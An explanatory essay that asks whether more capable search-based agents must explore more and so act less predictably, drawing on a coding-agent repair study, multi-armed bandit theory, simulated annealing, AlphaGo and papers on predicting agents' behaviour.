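# Do more capable search-based agents have to explore more and act less predictably?

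## The claim, and four meanings of "unpredictable"

A search-based agent is a program that decides what to do by generating candidate actions or plans and comparing them. Chess engines work this way, as do many language-model systems that write and repair software. When such an agent doesn't yet know how good its options are, it faces a trade-off between exploitation, which means taking the option that currently looks best, and exploration, which means trying another option for what it might learn. Exploring gives a worse result whenever the other option turns out to be worse, but an agent that never explores can permanently miss a better one.

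One worry about advanced AI, based on this trade-off, is that more capable agents will have to try more unfamiliar things, which will make them harder for people to predict and therefore more dangerous. Whether the worry is sound depends heavily on what "more capable" and "unpredictable" mean, and each term has several quite different meanings.

### A repair that failed five times

*SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, running on the language model GLM-5.1, that had to fix a bug in schemars, a software project written in Rust. The agent tried five times from scratch and failed in much the same way. It changed one line, went back to reading files, and never ran the tests that could have shown whether the change worked.

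The researchers then built a program to detect this pattern and ran a new round of attempts. When the agent again edited the code and went back to reading, the program had it propose eight next actions, which included only three distinct ideas. The default was to keep reading, and one alternative was to run the project's tests. The program made two copies of the workspace, carried out one of these actions in each for a few steps, and compared the results. More reading produced no evidence either way, while the tests ran and passed. The program discarded the copy in which the agent kept reading, and the agent continued from the other and produced a patch that fixed the fault. Four of the five new attempts succeeded.

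Sticking with the default here was exploitation, though the agent did it without much thought. Running the tests was exploration, because the agent was first inclined to do something else and ran the trial to learn something. Exploration cost is the reward lost, or the harm done, by trying options that turn out worse. It was small in this project, even though most of the alternatives were rejected. Across 300 software faults, Li and colleagues completed 968 such comparisons and kept the alternative in 362. The short trial runs used about 2 percent of all the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in that round of attempts, and thinking up the candidates used over five times as many tokens as trying them.

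Failed attempts did little harm because the program could discard them. This is internal search, in which an agent tries options in a model, a simulator or written reasoning and discards what fails. External exploration happens in the real environment, where each attempt has effects. If the agent had tested its guesses on a live payment system, a wrong one could have charged real customers. Much recent work on coding agents adds internal search. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on steering such agents, lists examples including Tree of Thoughts, which branches over alternative lines of written reasoning, and SWE-Search, which explores a tree of alternative repairs. An agent that searches internally may reject dozens of bad ideas before its user sees a patch.

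### Three premises, and what "stronger" could mean

Spelled out, the worry is a chain of three premises:

1. Stronger agents must explore more.
2. Exploring more makes an agent's actions less predictable.
3. Less predictable agents are less safe, or unsafe in a different way.

Published work tends to support single steps in the argument. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, held that every autonomous learning agent must sometimes explore, and that this can be dangerous because the agent does not understand well what its exploratory actions will do. This does not show that agents must explore more as they become more capable. The paper also complicates the step from unpredictability to danger. An agent that explores by following a coherent plan over a long period could do more harm than one that acts at random, because a bad plan followed consistently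 "may be more insidious than mere random actions".

Other arguments for unpredictability don't rely on exploration. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, links it to autonomy, saying that autonomous systems tend to be less predictable than passive, obedient ones. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) links it to intelligence itself and offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even knowing its final goals.

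"Stronger" has at least four readings, and they do not all change exploration in the same direction. One is that the agent knows more. Exploration provides information, so a well-informed agent has less to gain from it. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues ran experiments with artificial agents that searched for food, and found that exploration seemed to help when the food was scattered at random, while exploitation did better when all of it was in one part of the environment. On this reading, the first premise looks nearly backwards.

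An agent may instead have more computation, which lets it compare more candidates before it acts, so its internal search grows. Its external exploration might grow too, or it might shrink because the agent has already rejected the poor options in simulation.

Having more available actions favors exploration more clearly. A coding agent that can install packages and query databases has more untested options than one that can only edit files, at least until it learns what those options do. Longer tasks also favor exploration, because the agent can use what it learns early in more of its later choices. In practice, a developer who releases a better-informed model will often trust it with longer tasks too, which increases the value of exploring even as the model's better knowledge reduces it.

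### Directed and random exploration

The effect of a longer task is easiest to see in people. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, had volunteers play two slot machines with different average payouts. In each game, players followed instructions for the first four plays, then had either one free choice or six. The researchers looked only at the first free choice, when players in long and short games could have exactly the same evidence.

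In some games the instructed plays sampled one machine once and the other three times. Players then chose the less-sampled machine more often when six choices lay ahead than when only one did. This is directed exploration: seeking out the uncertain option on purpose. In other games the instructed plays sampled each machine twice, so neither had more to teach. Players still picked the machine with the lower average more often in the long games. This is random exploration, which works by adding noise to the choice. A model with one term for each captures the difference:

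ΔQ = ΔR + A·ΔI + b + n

The player picks the right-hand machine when ΔQ is positive. ΔR is the difference in average reward so far, ΔI marks which machine offers more information, b is a habit of favoring one side, and n is noise. The size of A measures directed exploration, and the spread of n measures random exploration. Both increased in the longer games. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, an earlier study with the same task, reported the same increases. The two kinds of exploration also seem to be separable in the brain. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of that region affected directed but not random exploration.

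Whether exploring makes actions less predictable, as the second premise claims, depends largely on which term produces the exploration. An agent with a large A and no noise will explore a great deal, but anyone who knows the formula and the evidence can predict what it will do.

Programmers have the same two tools. *Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter, describes a rule called softmax, under which an agent picks an action of estimated value Q with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.8, the agent picks the better one 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. The chapter's alternative is optimism, where the agent starts with a high estimate for every untried action and always takes the action that looks best. The agent then explores without choosing at random, because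 untried actions look good until it tries them.

An agent that explores at random learns what happens when others don't expect an action, which may differ from what happens once they do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with an applicant for a job as a security guard. A single random theft might go unpunished as an anomaly, but an applicant who stole habitually wouldn't get the job, because the interviewer would expect the thefts. Predictability can therefore change how much an agent gains from an action, apart from any effect on safety.

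### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

An agent can be unpredictable because it chooses at random. The usual measure of this is policy entropy, which is higher when the agent's probabilities are spread more evenly over its possible next actions or tokens. Researchers monitor it when they train reasoning models. With two possible actions, the entropy is 1 bit if both are equally likely, 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and zero if the agent is certain to take one of them.

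An agent can also give different results when someone runs it again on the same task. This is distinct from the previous property, since either can occur without the other. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a Qwen3 language model one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always takes the most probable token. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which Richard Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight. The texts differed because a server groups requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. When they used software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

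The reverse also happens. Li and colleagues' coding agent drew its tokens at random, yet on 249 of the 300 faults its first five attempts all had the same result. It fixed 37 of those faults every time and never fixed the other 212. Consistency in outcomes across runs is therefore separate from consistency in the steps taken, and someone who relies on an agent may care about only one.

A third source of unpredictability is the observer's limits. An agent's choice can follow strictly from things the observer does not know or cannot work out, so it surprises the observer without being random. Scientists studying people mistake such choices for random ones. Wang and Wilson showed players the same game twice, minutes apart, without telling them. If the players' variability were pure noise, and a player picked the lower-paying machine with probability p, the two answers would differ with probability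 2p(1−p), or 42 percent of the time for p = 0.3. If the choices followed entirely from what the players had seen, the answers would never differ. The actual rate was in between. At least 14 percent of the variability that researchers would have classed as random exploration was a fixed response to the game, and some of the remaining 86 percent may have had causes that nobody measured.

Finally, people call behavior unpredictable when it is erratic, meaning that it varies between runs, or within one, in ways that serve no stable purpose. The hot mess hypothesis is about this kind of unpredictability. It holds that the mistakes of more capable models will scatter in all directions instead of serving some wrong goal. Entropy is a poor guide to whether behavior is erratic. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 120 recorded runs of three coding agents.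 Successful runs balanced looking around, proposing fixes and testing them, while failing runs tended to cycle through the same actions without adapting. An agent in such a loop is very easy to predict but useless. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) points out that low entropy late in a run can mean either that the agent is closing in on a solution or that it is stuck. Conversely, game-playing agents often jerk a paddle back and forth while the ball is far away, which looks senseless but does not hurt their play.

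### An explorer, a noisy agent and a chess master

Three simple agents show how far these meanings come apart.

| Agent | Chooses at random? | Differs between runs? | Surprises an observer who knows less? | Lacks a stable purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer with a fixed rule | No | Only if the feedback differs | Yes, if the observer does not know the rule | No |
| Noisy agent that learns nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes, and experts too | Yes |
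| Chess master against an amateur | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

Suppose an optimistic explorer has two repair methods and initially estimates the value of each at 10, but they actually yield 6 and 4. It tries the first method on its list, gets 6 and lowers that estimate to 6. Its estimate for the second method is still 10, so it tries that next, gets 4, and uses the first method from then on. Given the same feedback, it will take the same steps every time, so the second premise is false as a general rule. A narrower and more plausible premise is that agents which explore by adding noise become less predictable the more noise they add.

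The noisy agent is the converse. Suppose it picks a method at random each morning and keeps no record of the results. Its entropy is as high as possible, but it does not explore, because it never chooses a method in order to learn something. Repeated sampling from a language model can come close to this. When the agent in *SWE-Trail* failed at a fault five times, each attempt started without knowledge of the others, so the agent learned nothing from one attempt to the next. The failed attempts also varied little, mostly changing the same files. Their average overlap was 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, and the sets were identical on 93 of 198 faults.

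### Foreseeing the win without the moves

The chess master is the hardest of the three cases, and the closest to what people fear from a very capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed it in two posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he argues that his belief that Garry Kasparov plays better than some lesser grandmaster is about how the game will end, since he would make the same guess about either player's next move. He expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the streets.

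The companion post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, separates this kind of surprise from noise. Yampolskiy quotes its conclusion, that intelligence involves "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* sets out the argument using IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Suppose an amateur writes down the probability of each move Deep Blue might make in every position, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The amateur is then equally uncertain about each player's next move. But if Deep Blue makes a move the amateur thought unlikely, the amateur should expect to lose sooner, because the machine has probably found something good, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, so the amateur should expect to win sooner.

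A probability for each move therefore leaves out most of what matters about an opponent. A system also doesn't need much intelligence to have unpredictable steps and a predictable outcome. You can read the coming temperature off a thermostat's dial, even though nobody can say exactly when it will switch the heating on.

The best-known example comes from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which played its second game against the champion Lee Sedol on 10 March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reported that AlphaGo won the game with moves that surprised the expert commentators. One of them, move 37, had a chance of 1 in 10,000, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. Google Arts & Culture explains that this was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a player would choose the move. The number therefore measures how far the move was from ordinary play, although people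 sometimes take it as a sign of how randomly AlphaGo played. In the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, move 37 was exploitation, because AlphaGo had done its exploring beforehand, in millions of imagined or practice positions, and was now playing to win.

Two games later Lee played move 78, which Google DeepMind puts at the same odds, and won that game, though he lost the match 4–1. The weaker side can surprise the stronger one too, which fits poorly with Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the observed.

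Yampolskiy's proof has a related weakness. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This holds for someone who predicts by unaided thought, but not for someone who runs a second copy of a repeatable program and observes its moves. Yampolskiy also grants that predictions better than chance remain possible. Arbital notes that people may already know the best play in a very simple, closed domain, in which case a stronger player couldn't surprise them.

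Yudkowsky's argument has a weakness too, because it assumes that the driver knows the streets. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned the exact effect of two treatments and always picks the one with the higher expected score. The patients then start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. The AI could have either of two internal models of the world that fit every past observation equally well. Under the first, with the new drug, treatment 1 works for four of five equally common types of patient and treatment 0 for one. Under the second, treatment 1 works for two types and treatment 0 for four. An observer who knows the AI's objective and has watched everything it ever did still cannot predict which treatment it will choose, although the choice is not random.

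Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions in the new setting, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical AI is neither. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions. The paper's formulas require data on the outcomes of every available decision, and an agent that always did the same thing in training would not provide it. Bellot and colleagues suggest that this requirement is reasonable if the agent explored for some time before settling on a course of action. In that case, early exploration makes the agent's later behavior easier to predict.

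## Bandit theory: how much exploration a good agent cannot avoid

Whether stronger agents must explore more is partly a mathematical question, and statisticians have studied a simple version of it since 1933. In this version, called the multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces a slot machine with K levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at random around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. In each of T rounds, the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The goal is to collect as much as possible over all the rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* traces the problem to William Thompson, who worried about the cruelty of running a medical trial without adjusting it as one drug came to look better. In such a trial, each arm is a treatment, and each pull gives that treatment to one patient. Technology companies now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements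 and news stories, and researchers use bandit problems to test language models.

Theorists score a player by regret, the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. If the best arm pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.5, each pull of the other arm adds 0.1 to the expected regret. So if even a good player must have some minimum regret, it must also pull the worse arms some minimum number of times.

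### The Lai–Robbins bound

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved such a limit. In a long game of T rounds, any consistently good policy must pull each worse arm at least about

ln T / KL

times on average. "Consistently good" means that, whatever the arms pay, the policy's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, even T^0.01. Without this condition the result would be false. A policy that always pulls the left arm never explores and has no regret at all if the left arm happens to be best, but it loses a fixed amount in every round if it isn't.

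KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how much evidence one pull of the worse arm gives, on average, that the arm really is worse. For arms that pay either 1 or 0, where the worse arm pays with probability p and the best with probability q, the formula is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

Suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.6. A win on the worse arm is misleading, because it would be 1.2 times as likely if the arm paid 60 percent of the time. A loss favors the truth by a factor of 1.25. Wins and losses are equally common, so their effects nearly cancel, and the log of the likelihood ratio in favor of the truth grows by an average of ½ ln 1.25 − ½ ln 1.2, or about 0.0204, per pull. After 100 pulls, the evidence typically favors the truth by a factor of less than 8.

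Dividing ln T by 0.0204 gives the number of pulls that the worse arm needs:

| Rounds | Pulls of the worse arm | Share of all rounds | Expected reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 338 | 34% | 34 |
| 10,000 | 451 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 100,000 | 564 | 0.56% | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 677 | 0.07% | 68 |

Each tenfold increase in the length of the game adds about 113 pulls of the worse arm, so an agent with a longer task pulls that arm more often in total but in a rapidly shrinking share of its rounds. In a randomly chosen round of the million-round game, the agent would almost certainly pull the better arm.

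The proof compares the real world with a hypothetical one. Suppose the arms' average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5 in the real world, while in the hypothetical world the second arm's average is slightly above 0.6 and everything else is the same. The second arm is best in the hypothetical world, so a consistently good policy must pull it in nearly every round there, and the probability of pulling it only a few hundred times must be tiny, roughly 1/T. But the agent can tell which world it is in only by pulling the second arm, and after m pulls the evidence typically favors the real world by a factor of about e^(m·KL). Stopping at m pulls can therefore be at most about e^(m·KL) times as likely in the real world as in the hypothetical one. If m is well below ln T / KL, the probability of stopping there in the real world is still close to zero, so the policy will almost always pull the second arm more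 than m times even though it is worse.

The logarithm arises because an agent that wrongly gives up on the best arm loses a little reward in every remaining round. The longer the game, the surer the agent has to be before giving up on an arm.

The bound is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as T grows without limit, and the figure for 1,000 rounds is rough. A player who tossed a coin in every round would pull the worse arm about 500 times, not many more than the bound's 338. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that a policy could pull the same arm for the first 10^100 rounds and still meet the condition. They also give a version for games of fixed length, which depends on the total regret the policy may have in the real and rival worlds together. If that total may reach 100, the minimum number of pulls of the worse arm is zero in 1,000 rounds and only about 130 in a million. The slow growth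 is much better established than any single number in the table.

The bound counts every pull of the worse arm, including some that aren't exploration. Early on, the worse arm may look better by luck, and an agent that pulls it for that reason is exploiting a mistaken belief.

### What raises the minimum, and what lowers it

The formula has no term for the agent's intelligence, and the bound holds even for a policy with unlimited computing power, because an agent can learn about an arm's rewards only by pulling it. So of the four meanings of "stronger", only more computation leaves the minimum unchanged. It can help an agent reach that minimum, which lets it explore less than a cruder agent would on the same problem. The other three meanings change the problem or what the agent knows about it.

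The minimum amount of exploration grows only logarithmically with the length of the task, so going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles it. A task can also be too short for the agent to try everything. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler who plays while waiting for friends to finish another game. If he expects fewer plays than there are arms, he does better to stay with the best of the first few arms he tries.

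Adding actions matters more, because each worse arm has to be tried a minimum number of times. With 99 arms that pay 0.5 and one that pays 0.6, the bound for a million rounds comes to about 67,000 exploratory pulls, or 6.7 percent of the total. Worst-case regret is the regret when an adversary who knows the policy picks the worst payoffs for it. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that this is at least √((K−1)T)/27 when the payoffs have normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The adversary finds an arm that the policy rarely pulls, which must exist because the pulls are divided among K arms, and makes it the best by about √(K/T). That gap is too small to detect in so few pulls, but over T rounds it adds up to a loss of order √(KT). Known algorithms come within a constant factor of this, and *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves a bound of order √(KT ln T)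 for Thompson sampling. Quadrupling either the number of arms or the number of rounds therefore doubles the worst-case regret, though with more rounds the loss per round is halved.

These results assume that pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others, but in practice that is rarely true. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter with 184,756 possible routes to work. She could not try them all, but because the routes share roads, she learned something about thousands of other routes on each trip. A coding agent that learns how one database command behaves also learns something about similar commands. The number of actions therefore overstates how much such an agent has to explore.

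The number of times an agent must pull the worse arm depends heavily on the gap between the arms. If the worse arm paid 0.3 instead of 0.5, about 75 pulls would be enough in a million rounds, but at 0.55 it would need almost 2,700. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of pulls. An agent that reasons well therefore may not need fewer experiments. It may rule out all the obviously bad plans by reasoning alone, leaving plans so close in value that only many trials could show which is best. However, each of those trials gives up little reward, and the agent can choose not to find out which plan is best.

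Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the minimum amount of exploration. The bound doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out the rival world used in the proof. In one of Lattimore and Szepesvári's exercises, each arm's reward is always exactly 1 above or 1 below its mean, with equal probability. An agent that knows this can calculate an arm's mean once it has seen both rewards, which takes three pulls on average. After doing this for every arm, it never has to explore again, however long the game lasts.

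Ordinary background knowledge helps less. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that recommends 100 of 1,000 items to each of 20,000 visitors, and measured regret in lost clicks. An algorithm that started with accurate beliefs about how often people click on such items had an average regret of 71.5, compared with 82.5 when it started by treating every click rate as equally plausible. Wrong beliefs can do much more harm than vague ones, because an agent that is sure an arm is bad will not collect the evidence that would correct that belief. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that a policy that relies too heavily on its assumptions is brittle, and that overconfidence can be devastating in bandit problems.

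Finally, an agent can settle for less than the best action. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) considers K actions whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, where one try reveals an action's value exactly. After t tries, the chance that any agent has found the best action is at most t/K, which is tiny if K is in the billions. An agent that insists on the best will therefore keep trying new actions for as long as most remain untried. But an agent that stops at the first action worth at least 0.95 needs only about 20 tries on average, however large K is.

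Russo and Van Roy compare these two attitudes using discounted regret, in which each round's loss counts α times as much as the previous round's, with α below 1. With an unlimited number of actions, the perfectionist's regret is 1/(2(1−α)), while the satisficer's is at most 1/√(1−α). For α = 0.9999, the perfectionist's regret is 5,000 and the satisficer's is at most 100. More options lead to more exploration only if the agent is trying to find the best one.

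Premise 1 thus holds for some kinds of strength and fails for others. Longer tasks slowly raise the minimum amount of exploration an agent needs, while the right kind of knowledge can remove that minimum. The premise is strongest for an agent that has a fast-growing set of unrelated, untested actions and seeks the best action rather than settling for a good one.

### Changing environments

In all of these problems the payoffs stay fixed, so the agent's exploration fades away as it learns. If the payoffs drift, old evidence becomes less reliable. An arm that was worse last month may be the best today, and an agent that no longer pulls it will not find out. Russo and colleagues conclude that an agent in such an environment should never stop exploring. They make the agent gradually forget what it has learned, so that it always stays uncertain enough to explore. In one simulation it discounts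 its evidence about every arm by 1 percent per round, so it never has more than about 100 pulls' worth of evidence about any arm.

Suppose a policy for two arms has a regret of R in a problem that never changes. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, if T is large enough, there is a problem with at most two changes in which the same policy has a regret of at least T/(22R). With the table's figures, R = 68 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 670, or about ten times R. The regret is higher because an agent that explores as little as possible while the problem is stable notices a change too late.

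How much an agent should explore also depends on how fast the world changes. When it changes very quickly, what an agent learns is out of date before it can use it, and Russo and colleagues suggest that exploring less may then work better. A better-informed agent may also explore less because it can predict some changes. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of gym advertisements, which people welcome more in January than in July. An algorithm that ignores the date has to keep rechecking customers' tastes, while one that takes the date into account can learn the stable seasonal pattern once.

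The theory also assumes that a bad pull affects only that round's reward. If one arm could destroy the machine, pulling every arm a few hundred times would be a bad policy.

### Three ways to explore

The bound sets a minimum for how often an agent must try worse arms, but it doesn't require the agent to choose them at random. Algorithms differ in how they choose, as an example from Russo and colleagues shows. An agent has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 only five times, with two successes. Action 1 looks best and action 2 is almost certainly worse, but action 3's success rate is still very uncertain. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the best average, would choose action 1 and would probably never return to action 3.

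The **ε-greedy** algorithm takes the best-looking action most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random from all of them. With ε = 0.1, it chooses action 1 about 93 percent of the time and each of the others about 3 percent of the time. It tries action 2 as often as action 3, although another trial of action 2 is nearly worthless. If ε stays constant, the agent never stops wasting trials. In the game with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, it pulls the worse arm at least 50,000 times in a million rounds, compared with the 677 that Lai and Robbins's bound requires. Programmers can avoid this by shrinking ε over time, but the best rate of decrease depends on the gap between the arms, which the agent doesn't know.

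The **upper confidence bound (UCB)** algorithm scores each action by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average so far, then takes the action with the highest score. One version of the bonus is √(1.5 ln t / n), where t is the current round number and n is how often the agent has tried the action. In the example, action 1 scores 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71, action 2 scores 0.51, and action 3 scores 0.40 + 1.51 = 1.91, so the agent takes action 3. The bonus for action 3 shrinks with each trial. If the action keeps succeeding 40 percent of the time, its score drops below that of action 1 after about 120 trials in total, and the agent goes back to action 1. Because ln t keeps rising, the bonus slowly grows for an action the agent has stopped taking, and the agent eventually tries it again.

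UCB is deterministic unless it breaks ties at random. In terms of Wang and Wilson's model, it has a large information bonus and no noise.

**Thompson sampling**, Thompson's own method from 1933, does use chance. For each action, the agent works out how plausible every possible success rate is, given the evidence. It then draws one rate at random for each action according to those plausibilities, and takes the action with the highest draw. The draws for actions 1 and 2 always land close to 0.6 and 0.4, while those for action 3 vary widely and are sometimes the highest. The agent therefore chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities, given the evidence so far, that each is the best action.

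A Thompson-sampling agent is therefore random only to the extent that it is uncertain about which action is best. Its policy entropy in the example is about 0.68 bits, and this falls toward zero as evidence accumulates and one action's probability approaches 1. Russo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated games with three arms with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. By the thousandth round, the agent chose the best arm in the vast majority of games. An observer would find this agent hard to predict at first but easy to predict once it has learned.

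### Whether exploring well requires randomness

Agents can reach the minimum without randomizing. A rule in Lai and Robbins's paper does so by taking the arms in turn, comparing an optimistic estimate of each one with the average of the current leader, and pulling whichever is higher. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* later showed that a class of similar rules is asymptotically optimal both for fixed payoffs and when averaged over prior beliefs. An older rule of Robbins's is even easier for an observer to follow. As the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes it, the player pulls the arm with the better average except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when the player pulls the arm with fewer trials. An observer who had the list of those times would know before the game began when each experiment would happen.

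More computation may remove one reason to randomize. When the agent has a prior belief about each arm and future rewards count for steadily less, the best possible policy is to calculate a number for each arm, called the Gittins index, and pull the arm with the highest index. This policy also involves no chance. For a game of fixed length, calculating the best policy soon becomes impractical. Lattimore and Szepesvári estimate that 50 rounds with five arms already involve about 10^11 possible states. Programmers like Thompson sampling partly because it works well with little computation, so some of its randomness replaces calculations that the agent can't carry out.

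Problems in which one step leads to the next give a further reason to limit randomness. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a long corridor and doesn't know which end has the reward. An agent that draws one hypothesis at the start, such as "the reward is on the left", and acts on it for the whole attempt walks straight to one end and learns the answer. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step wanders back and forth. If each end is 20 steps away, it needs about a million attempts on average before it first gets there. As tasks get longer, useful exploration tends to look more like carrying out a plan, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considered more dangerous than random actions.

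Bandit theory thus supports only the narrower form of premise 2, about agents that explore by adding noise, and for Thompson sampling only while the agent is still uncertain. In one sense, the theory also reverses the premise, because a greedy agent doesn't choose randomly, yet its results vary a great deal between runs. If a mediocre arm happens to give a reward on its first two pulls, the agent may stay with it for the rest of the game, while in another run the same agent finds the best arm at once.

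Good policies have a milder form of the same problem. Another of Lattimore and Szepesvári's exercises shows that if a policy's average regret is close to the Lai–Robbins minimum on every problem, then on some problems the variance of its regret must grow almost in proportion to T. Suppose an agent in the million-round game has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly abandoning the better arm near the start, which would add about 100,000 to its regret. That chance raises its average regret by only 0.1, but it gives the regret a standard deviation of about 100, more than its average regret of 68. With some extra exploration, the agent would try the worse arm more often but make this mistake less often, so its users could rely more on the outcome of the game.

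## Annealing and tree search: randomness inside the search, settled choices outside it

In a bandit problem, every pull of a worse arm loses real reward. Many agents can instead do most of their exploring inside a calculation, where a bad option wastes only computing time. Two well-studied examples are simulated annealing, which engineers use to lay out computer chips and plan routes, and the tree search in game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. Both examine many options that look worse than the best one found so far, yet their final choices can be quite predictable.

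### Local minima and the Metropolis rule

*Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) deals with problems that have far too many solutions to check one by one. Its classic example is the traveling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A simple program starts with any tour, tries small changes such as reversing one stretch, and keeps those that shorten the trip. It stops at a local minimum, a tour that no single small change can shorten, although a quite different tour may be shorter.

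Boese and Kahng, in *Simulated Annealing of Neural Networks*, give a six-city example with 60 possible tours, few enough to check by hand. Four of the cities are at the corners of a rectangle 100 wide and 200 tall, the other two are close together just left of the center, and all travel follows a grid. The shortest tour has a length of 680 and visits the middle pair from the left side of the rectangle. Another tour, with a length of 720, visits them from the right side, and no single reversal shortens it. To get from this tour to the shortest one, the program must first accept a tour of length 800 or more, at least 80 longer than the one it has.

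Simulated annealing allows such steps by chance. The program proposes a random change and works out ΔE, the amount by which the change would make the solution worse. It always accepts a change that makes things no worse. It accepts any other change with probability

exp(−ΔE/T),

where T is a temperature that the programmer controls. This is the Metropolis rule, which physicists had devised to simulate the jostling of atoms. If a step is worse by 1, the program accepts it 61 percent of the time at T = 2 and 14 percent of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1, it accepts such a step about once in 22,000 tries.

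The program starts hot and cools slowly, like metal being annealed. In an example by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, with cities placed in nine separate clusters, the program settled the large features of the tour first and the details later. At a temperature of 1.2, the paths within each cluster were still completely disordered, but long trips across the gaps were already becoming rare. Below 0.4, the routes between clusters no longer changed, while the program kept improving the routes within them.

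On evenly scattered cities, always going to the nearest unvisited city gave an average step of about 1.12 on the paper's scale. Annealing gave 0.95 or less with up to 6,000 cities, so its tours were at least 15 percent shorter. Cooling too fast spoils the result because the program freezes into whatever arrangement it is in. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected a similar limit on the common practice of running a simple improvement program many times from random starting points.

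### Hajek's theorem and the cost of a deep minimum

How slowly the program has to cool depends on how deep the local minima are. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest amount by which the solution must get worse before the program can reach a better one. For the six-city tour of length 720, the depth is 80.

Hajek's *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) gives the exact condition for schedules in which the temperature at step k is

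T = c / log(k+1),

where log is the natural logarithm. The probability that the program is at a global minimum, one of the best solutions of all, approaches 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't global.

This follows from the Metropolis rule. At temperature T, the chance of escaping from a minimum of depth d in one try is roughly exp(−d/T), which becomes 1/(k+1)^(d/c) under Hajek's schedule. If c equals d, the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the program will eventually escape, however often it falls back in. If c is half of d, the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These add up to about 0.64, so the program may well stay trapped forever.

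A schedule that meets the condition can be extremely slow. The program takes about e^(c/0.1) steps to cool to T = 0.1, where it rarely accepts a step that is worse by 1. Doubling the depth of the deepest minimum squares the number of steps, from about 22,000 at depth 1 to about 485 million at depth 2. At depth 3, the program needs more than 10 trillion.

Harder landscapes thus require more exploration, but this doesn't support premise 1, the claim that stronger agents must explore more, because depth is a property of the problem. A faster computer finishes the 485 million steps sooner but still has to take all of them, and a weak searcher would face the same minimum. If people give their best programs the hardest problems, strength and exploration will rise together in practice, though neither causes the other.

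Skill can also make traps shallower or remove them, because a trap's depth depends partly on which changes the program can make. If the six-city program could move the middle pair of cities elsewhere in its tour, it could go from 720 to 680 in one step, and the trap would disappear. Kirkpatrick and colleagues remark that inventing effective moves takes insight into the problem. A searcher with that insight would need to accept fewer bad steps.

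### Keeping the best solution seen

Hajek's theorem concerns the solution the program holds at the end. Boese and Kahng point out that no sensible program simply returns that solution, since it can easily remember the best one it has seen and return that instead. They call the two approaches "where-you-are" and "best-so-far", and calculated a good 50-step temperature schedule for each on the six-city problem. The results below show how much longer the tours were, on average, than the shortest possible one.

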